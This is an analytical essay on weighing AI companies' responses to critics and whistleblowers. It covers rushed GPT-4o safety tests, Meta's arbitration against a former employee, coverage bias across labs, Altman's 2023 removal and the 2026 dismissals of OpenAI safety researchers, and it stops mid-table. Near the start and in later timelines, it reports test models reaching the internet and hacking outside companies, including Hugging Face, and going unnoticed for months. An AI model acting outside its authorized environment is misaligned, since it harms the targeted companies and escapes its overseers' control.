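A company's objection about context can be accurate and still leave out something important. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that Meta blamed Irregular, a contractor that helped run its tests, for wrongly giving a model access to the internet. Anthropic said the same misconfiguration led to three cases in which its models had hacked outside companies. Irregular said it had resolved the issues and was developing new testing standards, which fits the companies' account.

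The contractor's mistake explains how the models got online, but not why nobody noticed. In a letter to Amodei, the US congressman Greg Casar (2026) pointed out that, by Anthropic's own account, the earliest incident happened in April and went undetected for roughly three months. Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Casar also listed questions that Anthropic had not fully answered, including how often in the past year a model deployed inside the company had acted outside its authorized environment. Readers can check that list against Anthropic's reply, whether or not they agree with Casar that the reply was "insufficient".

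Anthropic had also assured Casar that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the behavior. Casar objected that nobody outside the company could check this claim while it withheld the logs. That is true, but the logs of a successful attack may contain details that could help other attackers, or confidential data from the companies the models hacked.

### The dispute over GPT-4o's safety tests

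In July 2024 the *Washington Post* published a story, reprinted in the *Sun Journal*, about GPT-4o, which OpenAI had launched that May. Three people familiar with the matter said that some members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressured to rush through a new testing protocol. The protocol was part of the company's preparedness framework, a procedure for checking whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon. GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply the framework.

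Lindsey Held, an OpenAI spokesperson, responded with an official statement, and a representative of the company's preparedness team spoke at greater length but anonymously.

| Allegation | OpenAI's reply | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Testers compressed the evaluations into one week | The representative agreed, but said a week was sufficient | Length conceded, inadequacy denied |
| Staff felt pressured to meet a launch date that leaders had set | The representative said the timing was "squeezed", and Held that the launch was "stressful for our teams" | Pressure largely conceded |
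| Employees complained about the schedule | None | Unanswered |
| OpenAI sent out invitations to a launch party before testing began | None | Unanswered |
| "We basically failed at the process" | Held said OpenAI "didn't cut corners", while the representative said this was "not the best way to do it" | Denied, with a partial concession |
| OpenAI treated the protocol as an afterthought | The representative described weeks of preparation and said top executives fully supported the team | Denied in detail |

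Both sides therefore agree that the evaluations took about a week, but they disagree about whether that was long enough. Held's phrase about corners doesn't help, because whether corners were cut depends on what a proper test would have included. A comparison of the tests the protocol required with those the team finished would be much more useful.

The representative's account is more informative than Held's because colleagues could contradict it. He said the team had held dry runs in the weeks before the launch and scheduled human evaluators in different cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. He also said that in April he and company leaders, including Mira Murati, had agreed to launch an earlier, already tested version of GPT-4o if the evaluations turned up anything alarming.

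If this is accurate, the word "afterthought" is unfair. But the fallback plan suggests that the launch date was nearly fixed, since a bad result would have changed which version OpenAI released, and not necessarily when. The short schedule affected reviewers as well as testers, as the team had warned the Safety Advisory Group, which advises leaders on the results, that the group would have limited time to analyze them.

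The representative had an interest in defending his team's work, so his admissions, including the remark "Let's not do it again", are more credible than his assurance that a week was enough.

The party is probably the least important detail in the story, though it is the most memorable. The *Post* reported that employees expected GPT-4o to pass, and people often plan celebrations for results they think likely. The party would matter more if the invitations had made managers reluctant to postpone the launch, but none of the quoted sources described that.

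Held also said that OpenAI had "conducted extensive internal and external" tests. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* reports that more than 100 external red teamers, people who try to provoke harmful behavior, had access to versions of the model from early March to late June 2024. Held's statement about external tests was therefore accurate, but this red teaming was separate from the one-week evaluations that the *Post*'s sources were complaining about. Some of the red teaming also took place after the launch, perhaps on the multimedia features that Held said OpenAI had initially held back.

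Held said OpenAI had committed to allowing more time for tests in future. If the *Financial Times* was right that the company later shortened its tests, that commitment lasted less than a year.

### Replies to the warnings of September 2026

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI immediately responded to Jacob Coxon's resignation posts, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) and the Associated Press story by Huamani (2026), *‘Gambling with our lives’*. Anthropic then told CBS that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", while OpenAI declined to comment to three outlets, according to paddo. Coxon had called Anthropic the most responsible company, and its safeguards could be among the strongest in the industry and still be too weak, so its statement didn't contradict him.

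Nolan reports that shortly before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in a blog post that a race toward self-improving AI was risky. He favored both voluntary steps to slow development and binding rules for all companies.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published four days after the resignation, Amodei (2026) accepted much of the criticism. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote, so that work on preventing risks could catch up. His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, including at Anthropic, and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He acknowledged that similar but less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic.

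Berkowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that the essay may not have been a direct answer to Coxon. Altman agreed with the essay the same day. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", which did not commit xAI to anything. Amodei was blunter in the CBS News interview *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, saying, "For too long the industry lied" about AI's risks.

Amodei conceded the danger and the need to slow down, but he did not accept Coxon's charge of irresponsibility. He wrote that Anthropic had "tried to prioritize caution over speed and prudence over profit". He also rejected the temporary ban on improving capabilities that Coxon had raised, because pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The blogger paddo complains that the essay leaves Anthropic to decide its own pace. The complaint is only partly fair, because Amodei also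 asked governments to impose requirements on frontier companies and to coordinate with one another.

A company can agree with a critic while giving up little. Experts, analysts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to be seeking public favor and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules, according to PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of wanting to concentrate power in Anthropic's hands. The best way to test such suspicions is to look at what the companies gave up.

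Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Altman promised evaluators access to OpenAI too. Keeping these promises could harm the companies considerably, because the evaluators might find something embarrassing.

Amodei (2026) later made a much smaller concession in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November. He announced that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research on making future models more capable. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) finds this hopelessly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He supposes that six more generations of Claude will follow once self-improvement takes off. Six waits would total 84 days, whereas Amodei had written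 in September that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. But Amodei called the wait a "first small step" and expected most of the extra time to come from coordination among companies and governments.

### Meta's arbitration against Sarah Wynn-Williams

Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook (now Meta), published the memoir *Careless People* in March 2025. The book includes allegations of sexual harassment, which Meta called "out-of-date and false", according to The Bookseller. Meta's response shows what a former employee of a frontier lab can face, though the book isn't evidence about how Meta tests AI models today, since Wynn-Williams worked there from 2011 to 2017.

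Meta also went to an emergency arbitrator, a private decision-maker that parties to a contract can use instead of a court. It argued that Wynn-Williams had signed a non-disparagement agreement when she accepted severance pay. The day after publication, after a hearing she did not attend, the arbitrator told her to stop promoting the book and, as far as she could, to stop its further publication. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that the ruling ordered no action by the publisher but barred her from making "disparaging, critical or otherwise detrimental comments" about Meta.

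Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, posted that the ruling "affirms" that her "false and defamatory book should never have been published", Fortune (2025) reported. But the arbitrator found that she had potentially broken a contract. A ban on critical comments also applies to true ones, so Meta could win without proving that anything in the book was false. Stone also said Meta had acted urgently because she had deliberately concealed the book project, according to Startup Daily.

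In June 2026 Wynn-Williams sued Meta, asking a federal court to lift the order. Meta responded that she was "trying to use the legal process to sell books". Selendy Gay's *Meta Sued Over Surveillance and Gag Order Silencing Whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams* (2026) gives her lawyers' account of the lawsuit. Pan Macmillan's *Careless People author Sarah Wynn Williams sues Meta* says that Meta took action against her after she appeared at the Hay Festival without speaking. Pan Macmillan profits from the book and from publicity about its suppression, but court filings could confirm what Meta objected to.

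She probably wants to sell books, as nearly every author does, but that doesn't show whether particular events happened. The arbitration is also weak evidence, because a company that cared about its reputation might enforce such a contract whether or not the book was accurate. It may do more to deter other potential critics. She says in her lawsuit that Meta is seeking $50,000 for each violation, according to Fortune (2026). At that rate, 20 critical interviews would cost a former employee $1 million.

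### OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofits

In 2025, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). The nonprofits said these formal demands for evidence were too broad and looked like intimidation. One of the nonprofits was Encode, an AI safety group that had supported SB 53. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) describes two subpoenas, one addressed to Encode and the other to its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, personally.

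Kwon said the subpoenas were part of OpenAI's defense against Musk's lawsuit. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments, and Kwon said OpenAI wanted to know whether competitors were behind its critics. He added that OpenAI was not separately suing Encode or Calvin. But Calvin had complained about the subpoenas themselves, and a subpoena can be expensive and frightening even for someone who isn't being sued.

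The stated reason is plausible for Encode. According to an article Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #15*, OpenAI asked for documents about any role Musk had in founding the group and for any communications between Musk, Encode and Mark Zuckerberg. Those requests match what Kwon said OpenAI was looking for. Calvin said no such documents existed, but that doesn't show OpenAI acted in bad faith, since a lawyer can't know what a search will find. The stated reason would be much weaker for any group that had taken no part in Musk's case, or for requests about a group's work on legislation.

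### When silence is reasonable

A company may have good reasons to say nothing. Suppose a lab dismisses an engineer for copying customers' data, and he tells a reporter that he lost his job for raising a safety concern. The lab could refute him by publishing his personnel file, but this might violate his privacy and invite a lawsuit. If the lab never comments on dismissals, its silence is equally likely whether he is lying or telling the truth, so it should not change anyone's mind. OpenAI denied that its dismissals of October 2026 were about speaking out, so readers can at least compare that denial with what emerges later.

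Lawyers also tell companies to stay quiet during litigation, because the other side can use a careless sentence in court. Describing a security weakness before engineers have fixed it would help attackers. US securities rules restrict what a company may say while it prepares to list its shares, as Anthropic was doing in September 2026, though Amodei still published a long essay then. A reporter who writes that a company "did not immediately respond" may have given it only an hour to answer. A company that still has not answered after several weeks has less of an excuse.

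A true defense can look weak for similar reasons. The best proof may be confidential, and lawyers tend to remove any detail that could turn out to be slightly wrong, which leaves a statement as vague as one a guilty company would make. Reporters may then print only one sentence of it. Being candid can make matters worse. In the case of GPT-4o, the representative who explained the preparations in most detail also supplied the most damaging quotations. Held's shorter statement gave critics less to use, but it was also less informative.

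Outside evaluators could help a company that is telling the truth but can't publish its evidence. For example, if METR had access to Anthropic's logs, it could report, without releasing them, whether the three hacking incidents were the only ones. Readers would still need to know which records the evaluators had seen and whether Anthropic could stop them from publishing unfavorable findings.

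## Why some developers are covered far more than others

Far more accusations become public about some labs than about others, and a company only has to answer the public ones. AIWI's list of 16 anonymous cases, which date from March 2025 to February 2026, contains seven about OpenAI, six about xAI, two about Meta and one about Anthropic, although AIWI itself attributes only six to OpenAI and five to xAI. None are about Google DeepMind or any Chinese developer.

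To build the collection, AIWI searched for every known whistleblowing case at leading AI and technology companies, found more than 70, and focused on those about safety at frontier labs. It worked from public material such as news articles and did not contact the companies. All 16 anonymous cases became public through journalists, so the collection can't include a complaint that no reporter wrote about.

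The entries also differ in how much they reveal about a lab. In two of the six xAI cases, the sources worked elsewhere. In one, a former Pentagon contracting official questioned how xAI had won a $200 million contract, and in the other, the sources knew about DOGE's use of Grok. One OpenAI case is about slow progress on Stargate, a data center project, which has little to do with safety. The Anthropic case is about the Pentagon dispute, so it is hardly a complaint about Anthropic.

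The media analysis firm CARMA counted news coverage by company in 6,006 articles from 500 major outlets between January and June 2026 (Sanchis, *Perceptions of AI*, 2026).

| Developer | Anonymous cases on AIWI's list | Share of company coverage, January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 7 | 21% |
| xAI | 6 | 6% |
| Meta | 2 | 4% |
| Anthropic | 1 | 17% |
| Google DeepMind | 0 | 1%, plus 16% for Google |
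| DeepSeek | 0 | 2% |

The 2025 figures match the period of the cases better. CARMA's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* puts OpenAI at 22% that year, and Anthropic and xAI at 4% each. OpenAI had more than five times Anthropic's coverage and seven times as many cases, so press attention could explain most of the gap in cases. It can't explain why xAI had six cases and Anthropic one, but chance might. If each of those seven cases had been equally likely to involve either company, a split at least that uneven would still occur one time in eight.

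### Events, disclosure and publication

A simple formula separates a lab's conduct from the attention it gets:

published reports = events × chance of disclosure × chance of publication

Suppose two labs each have 10 events in a year that a reporter would want to know about, such as a shortened test or an ignored warning, and the press publishes everything it hears. Employees of the first lab disclose 30% of the events, and employees of the second disclose 5%. On average, the public then sees three reports about the first lab and half a report about the second, a sixfold gap with no difference in conduct. Even if the second lab had 30 events, it would average half as many reports as the first.

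Editors can widen the gap. If they publish 80% of what they hear about the first lab, because it is famous, and 40% of what they hear about the second, the averages become 2.4 and 0.2, a twelvefold gap. The two chances also influence each other, since other employees learn from a published story which reporter to call.

Assuming again that the press publishes everything, the second lab has a 60% chance of a year without reports if there were 10 events, and a 90% chance if there were two. After a silent year, a reader who had thought 10 and two events equally likely should lower the probability of 10 from 50% to only 40% for the second lab, but to about 5% for the first.

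Nobody knows the real chances for any lab, but some of what raises or lowers them is public.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's fame makes almost any story about it worth printing. ChatGPT featured in 36% of the AI coverage CARMA examined for 2025. Musk's lawsuit forced the release of thousands of pages that no employee had to leak. OpenAI also has many former staff who are now freer to talk. AIWI cites an estimate that the company's exit agreements had bound more than 500 people.

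Turnover accounts for only part of the difference. Fortune (2025) reports figures from SignalFire, a venture capital firm, showing that OpenAI had kept 67% of the employees it hired over the previous two years, Google DeepMind 78% and Anthropic 80%. OpenAI therefore lost recent hires at a rate 65% higher than Anthropic did (33% against 20%), which can't by itself produce seven times as many cases.

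Few former Anthropic employees criticized the company publicly until 2026. They may have been content, or the severance agreements the company used until mid-2024 may have kept some quiet. People who join a lab because of its reputation for caution may also prefer to raise concerns internally.

That reputation can instead increase coverage once someone does complain, because a warning from inside the careful company makes a better story. Anthropic's share of coverage rose from 4% to 17% in the first half of 2026, which Sanchis attributes to its clashes with the US government. Mrinank Sharma's resignation letter came out in February, as that attention was growing. That week, Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* presented his departure and that of an OpenAI researcher who cited ethical concerns as part of a wave, though it added that most people at these companies remained optimistic.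 Jacob Coxon's posts followed in September. With its share of coverage roughly quadrupled, Anthropic would probably have attracted more published criticism in 2026 even if nothing inside the company had changed.

### Google DeepMind and Meta

A lack of former employees probably doesn't explain why the record on Google DeepMind is thin. Fortune (2026), citing data from Zeki, reports that DeepMind was hiring about two researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left in the third quarter of 2026, down from about 12 in early 2023. OpenAI hired 5.7 for each departure in 2025, and Anthropic hired 22. These ratios depend on how fast a lab is growing as well as on how many people leave.

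DeepMind's place inside Google is a more likely reason. Its staff work under the confidentiality rules of a very large corporation, and a decision about Gemini may involve product executives from outside the lab. Judging by the coverage figures, reporters then seem to write about "Google". An insider's complaint about Gemini could therefore be published without anyone counting it as a complaint about DeepMind.

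Google itself has had well-known whistleblowers. Jack Poulson resigned after about a month of asking internally for clarification about Dragonfly, a censored search engine that Google was secretly building for China. According to AIWI, Timnit Gebru's manager approved her disputed paper before executives blocked it. Both cases are several years old, and neither shows how DeepMind now treats someone who objects to a launch.

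Meta has a longer and better-known history of whistleblowers. Frances Haugen disclosed internal Facebook documents showing that the company knew its products caused harm, and AIWI credits her testimony with shaping online safety laws in the EU and Britain. Later employees could see that a leak might change something, and reporters and legislators gained experience with the company's internal documents. For Meta, this probably raises both chances in the formula, but most of the resulting record is about social media.

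One of Meta's two cases on the list concerns its AI models. Anonymous engineers said that Behemoth, the largest version of Llama 4, was not ready, and reports at the time alleged that Meta had submitted a specially optimized version of Llama 4 to a public benchmark instead of the one people could use. The benchmark allegation is about whether Meta advertised the model's abilities honestly. It matters for trust in the lab's other test results but does not show that the model was dangerous.

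### xAI's safety staff

By February 2026, half of xAI's founders had left. *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) counts two co-founders and at least six other researchers who had left in the previous few weeks. One of the co-founders, Jimmy Ba, had led research and safety, and he thanked Musk in his farewell post. Musk described some of the departures as a restructuring to "improve speed of execution", but a former employee quoted in The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company".

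That remark is an exaggeration, since xAI had a safety team, but the team was tiny. *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a *Washington Post* investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, cites two people for its report that the team had two or three members for most of 2025. It reports that similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals had dozens. Herald Business, summarizing a story in The Information, says xAI's team had about six members in late 2025 and later shrank.

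The two numbers could both be right if the team grew during the year, or if the sources disagreed about who belonged to it. The *Post* treats AI safety, product safety and model behavior as separate responsibilities, and three senior employees from those areas announced in early December that they were leaving. Even a team of six would be a small fraction of the size of competitors' teams. But a count of the team doesn't include engineers elsewhere in the company who do safety work as part of another job. xAI did not answer the *Post*'s questions.

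The *Post* had stronger evidence for its claims about sexual content. It obtained a waiver that asked staff to accept exposure to such material, and two former employees confirmed receiving it. It also verified instructions in the website's source code for one of Grok's companion characters to be jealous and sexually explicit. Two people said safety teams at the social network X had repeatedly warned management that its AI tools could produce illegal sexual images.

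Devin Kim, an engineer who joined xAI in 2024, has since come forward by name. He sued xAI and SpaceX in June 2026. Reuters' *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns* (2026) reports his claim that Ba dismissed him in September 2025, just before he was due to present to the company's leaders on AI safety. In October 2026 Kim told the New York City Council that he had warned that Grok could help people make bombs and biological weapons. He also testified that his boss had called safety work useless because AI would kill everyone anyway (Kang, *xAI Safety*, 2026).

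Kim can report first-hand what his boss told him, but he is seeking damages and now leads the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. In his lawsuit, he says Musk expected proper safety testing and Ba ignored this, whereas the former employees who spoke to reporters blamed Musk for loosening the limits. Kim gains little by excusing the owner of the companies he is suing, so his version deserves some weight. Both accounts may be true if Musk wanted tests for weapons risks but regarded limits on sexual content as censorship.

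The council hearing did little to settle why Kim lost his job. Gabriela Castillo Madrid, a SpaceX government relations manager, said she did not know about the dismissal. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, told reporters she believed this was a lie, but even if it was, that would not explain why Kim was dismissed.

xAI's six cases probably reflect both its conduct and its employees' readiness to talk. It had many recent leavers, and the more than 30 annotation workers who described users' requests for child sexual abuse material probably had less equity at stake than a senior researcher. Criticism from rival labs also drew attention to the company. But outside evidence shows that Grok's failures were real. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok generated 3 million sexualized images in 11 days around New Year, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children.

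### DeepSeek and other Chinese developers

DeepSeek's record is most likely empty because hardly anyone inside the company is in a position to talk. Lack of interest can't be the reason, since DeepSeek featured in 19% of the AI coverage that CARMA counted for 2025, second only to ChatGPT and far ahead of Claude at 4%.

The best-known reporting on DeepSeek's staff is about restrictions on them. In March 2025 insiders said employees who worked on its models had to hand over their passports. NDTV's *DeepSeek Asks Staff Not To Leave China, Takes Away Passports* cites three unnamed sources who said the purpose was to protect confidential data, possibly including state secrets. The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* notes it was unclear whether the company or the authorities had imposed the rule.

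By May 2026 such travel controls had spread to top researchers at other private AI companies, according to a Bloomberg report summarized in The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*. Employers sometimes presented the controls as company policy and sometimes as government guidance. The formal reason was that the researchers' work could give them access to state or commercial secrets.

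An engineer who told a foreign reporter about a skipped safety test might therefore be accused of revealing a state secret, which is a serious crime in China. Chinese newspapers are censored, so they are unlikely to pursue a story that embarrasses a company the government values. An engineer without a passport also can't resign and speak from abroad. None of this shows that DeepSeek neglects safety. A company that guards its secrets so strictly may even protect its models from theft better than some American labs do.

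Most of the remaining evidence about DeepSeek is what the company chooses to disclose. Royle (2026) describes a relaxed workplace without overtime or performance targets, unlike many Chinese technology companies, where 72-hour weeks are common, but this account comes from DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. It also covers working hours rather than what happens when someone objects to a release.

Researchers can learn a little more from documents that the company published for other reasons. Zegart and Johnston, in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek*, used the contributor lists of five DeepSeek papers to study its workforce. The first of those papers named 53 people in supporting roles, including 36 who annotated data and seven on a "Compliance Team". Outsiders have only anonymous estimates of the size of xAI's safety team, and these aren't comparable with DeepSeek's published compliance headcount,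 because compliance could mean obeying Chinese content rules and have nothing to do with dangerous capabilities.

### Comparing labs with unequal records

The fairest comparisons between labs use evidence that does not depend on insiders speaking. Common Sense Media (2026), which reviews technology for families, tested Grok through accounts that represented teenagers aged 13 to 17 and rated its overall risk "Unacceptable". Testers can run the same test on any public chatbot, including DeepSeek's. Anyone can also check whether a lab published a system card on launch day and whether its whistleblowing policy is public.

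Official filings can help too, but a lack of filings can be ambiguous. AIWI records that xAI sent no reports to the US clearinghouse for child sexual abuse material in 2024, while other companies sent 67,000 AI-related ones. A company might file nothing because its product is free of such material or because nobody there checks for it. In xAI's case, the annotation workers' accounts make the second explanation more likely.

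Some counts that seem neutral have the same bias as the press. OECD's *xAI's Grok Chatbot Generates Harmful Content Amid Lax Safety Controls* (2026) is an entry in an international database of AI incidents, and an AI system wrote it from news about former xAI employees. A lab whose staff never talk to reporters will have fewer entries of this kind, so ranking labs by number of incidents would make secretive ones look better.

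When insiders' accounts are the only evidence, it helps to compare the same kind of account across labs. The signing rates for *Pacing the Frontier* came from one text on one day, so despite their flaws they are more useful than a count of critics in the news. Liang's description of DeepSeek is better compared with what Altman and Amodei say about their own companies than with Kim's testimony.

On some questions, graders will not have enough evidence to compare developers. For example, a grader who wants to know whether employees can stop a launch has sworn testimony and documents about OpenAI, but almost nothing about Google DeepMind or DeepSeek. The grader should mark those two "unknown" and not rank them above OpenAI merely because fewer of their employees have complained.

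## Two episodes with conflicting accounts, worked through

When a company and its critics contradict each other, readers can compare their accounts systematically instead of choosing whom to trust. Some apparent contradictions then disappear because the two sides were answering different questions. The comparison has six steps.

1. Build a timeline, dating each event and each account of it separately. Someone who speaks late may have read what others said, and their interests may have changed since the event.
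2. List each claim with its source, how that person could know, and what they stand to gain.
3. Mark what all sides accept.
4. Trace every report to its origin, and count the origins instead of the reports.
5. Look for evidence that would come out differently under each version. Evidence that fits both equally well has a likelihood ratio of 1 and can't help.
6. Write down what remains unknown and who holds the record that would settle it.

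Years of interviews, documents and sworn testimony are now available on why OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman in November 2023, but there are only a few weeks of statements about the company's dismissal of three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026.

### The accounts of Altman's removal

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, his temporary replacement. The four were Ilya Sutskever, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora. Within five days the board agreed to bring Altman back.

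| Date | Account | Reason given for the removal |
|---|---|---|
| 17 November 2023 | The board's announcement | Altman was "not consistently candid" with the directors |
| 18 November 2023 | Memo to staff from Brad Lightcap, chief operating officer | A "breakdown in communication", not malfeasance or a safety problem |
| 20 November 2023 | Letter from most of the staff | None that the board had backed with written evidence |
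| 22 November 2023 | Reuters, citing unnamed people | In part, researchers' warning to the board about a powerful discovery |
| 8 March 2024 | OpenAI's summary of a review by the law firm WilmerHale | A loss of trust, not concern about product safety |
| May 2024 | Toner, on a podcast | Altman had withheld information, misrepresented events and sometimes lied |
| May 2025 | Books by Keach Hagey and Karen Hao | Sutskever and Murati had complained about Altman to directors |
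| October 2025 | Sutskever's deposition | A pattern of lying, documented mainly with Murati's screenshots |
| May 2026 | Trial testimony of Murati, McCauley and Toner | They could not rely on what Altman told them |

The board's announcement gave no example of Altman's lack of candor, and the employees complained in their letter that the directors had never supplied written evidence. The directors did have written evidence, because Sutskever had sent three of them his 52-page memo that autumn, with screenshots mostly from Murati. Sutskever and Murati still signed the employees' letter.

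Hagey reports that the directors felt they could not reveal how much of their case had come from Murati. If so, they kept quiet to protect a source, and people who took their silence to mean they had no case were wrong. Not everyone at OpenAI signed the letter. Leopold Aschenbrenner refused, according to his account of his 2024 dismissal, which Mowshowitz summarizes in *OpenAI #8*.

Most of the directors who had removed Altman left the board, and Platformer describes their replacements as more business-minded. Two of the new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, oversaw the WilmerHale review. The lawyers interviewed executives and former directors and examined more than 30,000 documents, so they had much better access than any reporter. But OpenAI published only a summary, and the *New Yorker*'s reporters later found that the firm had delivered its findings orally. The new directors also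 had an interest in the result, because they had taken over a company that was keeping Altman as its leader.

According to the summary, the old board had acted within its discretion, but quickly, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. The summary also stated that his conduct "did not mandate removal". This means only that the board was not obliged to dismiss him, though a reader could easily take it to mean that the lawyers had cleared him of lying. The summary did not state whether he had told the directors the truth.

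Toner was the first director to give detailed examples in public. Taylor responded by citing WilmerHale's conclusion that the decision had not arisen from concerns about product safety. This did not contradict her main charge, that Altman had misled the board.

### Which explanations survived

The board's original explanation has held up best. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever have all since said they lost trust in what Altman told them. Toner and McCauley said so after leaving the board, and Sutskever after publicly regretting his part in the removal. A techyes copy of an article from The Verge reports that Murati also testified that she couldn't trust everything Altman said.

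Lightcap's "breakdown in communication" is compatible with this but leaves out who was responsible. Two people can stop communicating because one of them lies, because the other is unreasonably suspicious, or because both are busy.

The reported discovery, known as Q*, has not held up as an explanation for the removal. Reuters had not seen the researchers' letter, and The Verge soon quoted a source who said the board had never received one. The directors later explained the removal without relying on Q*.

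Much of the case against Altman turned out to have come from two senior executives who were building OpenAI's models. That made it less convincing to blame his removal on directors who wanted to slow AI down, as many commentators had. But Sutskever's deposition doesn't entirely favor the board. He testified that he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year, and had waited until most directors were not obviously friendly with Altman. He also called the board inexperienced and the process rushed, which matches WilmerHale's finding of haste.

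The dispute over whether the removal was "about safety" is partly over what that phrase means. All sides accept that no dangerous product prompted the removal. But the directors say Altman concealed or misstated information, including some about safety reviews. A director may consider a model harmless and still object that the chief executive misdescribed how the company had checked it. WilmerHale's conclusion and Toner's complaint can therefore both be accurate.

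Nobody disputes that the memo existed, that the directors had lost confidence in Altman, or that they dismissed him without warning. People disagree only about whether he deserved it.

### How much of the case came from Murati

The charges against Altman have different origins, and some are much better supported than others.

| Charge | First-hand source | Source's interest | Does it rest on Murati? |
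|---|---|---|---|
| Altman did not tell the board before ChatGPT's release | Toner and McCauley | Defending their votes | No |
| He did not tell the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund | Toner, with filings that show the ownership | Defending her vote | No |
| He misreported one director's opinion of Toner to another | The directors involved | Defending their votes | No |
| He did not tell the board about GPT-4's test in India | McCauley | Defending her vote | No |
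| He said the legal team had exempted GPT-4 Turbo from a safety review | Murati | Now runs a competitor | Yes |
| He set executives against one another | Murati and Sutskever | Both now run competitors | Largely |
| Y Combinator had pushed him out for similar behavior | None, as Sutskever had it from Murati | Not applicable | Yes |

The last charge is the weakest. Murati had not worked at the incubator. Its co-founder Paul Graham, who is a longtime supporter of Altman but was there at the time, has publicly denied that it fired him.

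The charge about Toner is stronger. In October 2023 she had co-written a paper that compared OpenAI unfavorably with Anthropic, and Altman wanted her off the board. She says he lied to other directors to get her removed. Altman said in March 2024 that he should have handled a dispute with a former director "with more grace and care", but he did not concede that he had lied.

Readers are most likely to overcount sources for the GPT-4 Turbo story, which appears in Sutskever's memo, Hagey's book, and the testimony of both McCauley and Murati. Suppose Murati would be four times as likely to give this account if it were true as if it were false. A reader who started at 50% should then be 80% sure. Treating the four versions as independent would multiply the odds by four for each one and give 99.6%, which is far too high. The written messages are a better reason to go above 80%.

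Murati's interests have changed over time. The removal made her chief executive, though only for about two days. In March 2024 her lawyer denied that she had approached the board to get Altman fired, which could be true even though she gave Sutskever the screenshots. She left OpenAI that September to found Thinking Machines Lab. Three people who had followed her there returned to OpenAI in January 2026, and Fortune (2026) describes the company as having a single product and little to say about its business model. Rivalry could have influenced her testimony that spring, but it can't have changed the messages Altman and others wrote in 2023, although she chose which ones to pass on.

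Without everything that came from Murati, four charges remain, all about what Altman told the directors or failed to tell them. These are enough to support the board's original statement about candor, but they give much less support to the wider claim in Sutskever's memo that Altman habitually lied to his executives.

### What remains unknown about the removal

The largest open question is whether Altman misled people deliberately. If he was careless or forgetful, his misstatements should have helped him about as often as they hurt him, whereas deliberate ones should mostly have helped him. Nearly all the known incidents did help him, but his critics selected them and had little reason to include mistakes that hurt him. A fair test would need a neutral sample, such as everything he told the board in writing during 2023. WilmerHale may have had the documents to attempt this.

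Three smaller questions should be easier to settle. Jason Kwon's messages from 2023 could show what the legal team told Altman about GPT-4 Turbo. If Kwon advised him in writing that the model needed a review, it would be hard to call Altman's statement to Murati a misunderstanding, but an honest mistake would be more likely if the advice was ambiguous. The Deployment Safety Board's records would show whether the model went through a review anyway. OpenAI holds both sets of records. Notes of WilmerHale's interviews would show whether the directors described the same incidents in early 2024 as they did under oath two years later, but the firm and OpenAI can probably keep these confidential as legal advice.

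D'Angelo could also add a great deal. He voted to remove Altman and then stayed on the new board, so he could compare what persuaded the old directors with what the lawyers found. He has said far less in public than Toner.

### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni became public on 1 October 2026, when the *Wall Street Journal* reported it.

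| Date in 2026 | Event or statement |
|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its agents hacked the software company Hugging Face |
| Late August | METR publishes its findings on the attack |
| 1 September | The Information reports concerns about OpenAI's ability to monitor its Astra model |
| 12 September | Altman promises outside evaluators "employee-like access" |
| 1 October | OpenAI says the three "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" |
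| 7 October | A research leader at OpenAI tells staff, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns" |
| 8 October | The three publish a joint letter, and each posts an account of the dismissal |
| 9 October | OpenAI cites "a thorough investigation" and says the firings were not about safety concerns |
| 16 November | OpenAI announces agreements with METR and three other outside assessors |

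OpenAI had asked METR to investigate the Hugging Face attack from outside, and METR worked on it with another nonprofit, Redwood Research. Korbak was the technical contact for that investigation, and Balesni worked on OpenAI's own inquiry into the attack. Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

According to the three, OpenAI gave each of them a different reason.

| Person | Reason the person says OpenAI gave | The person's answer |
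|---|---|---|
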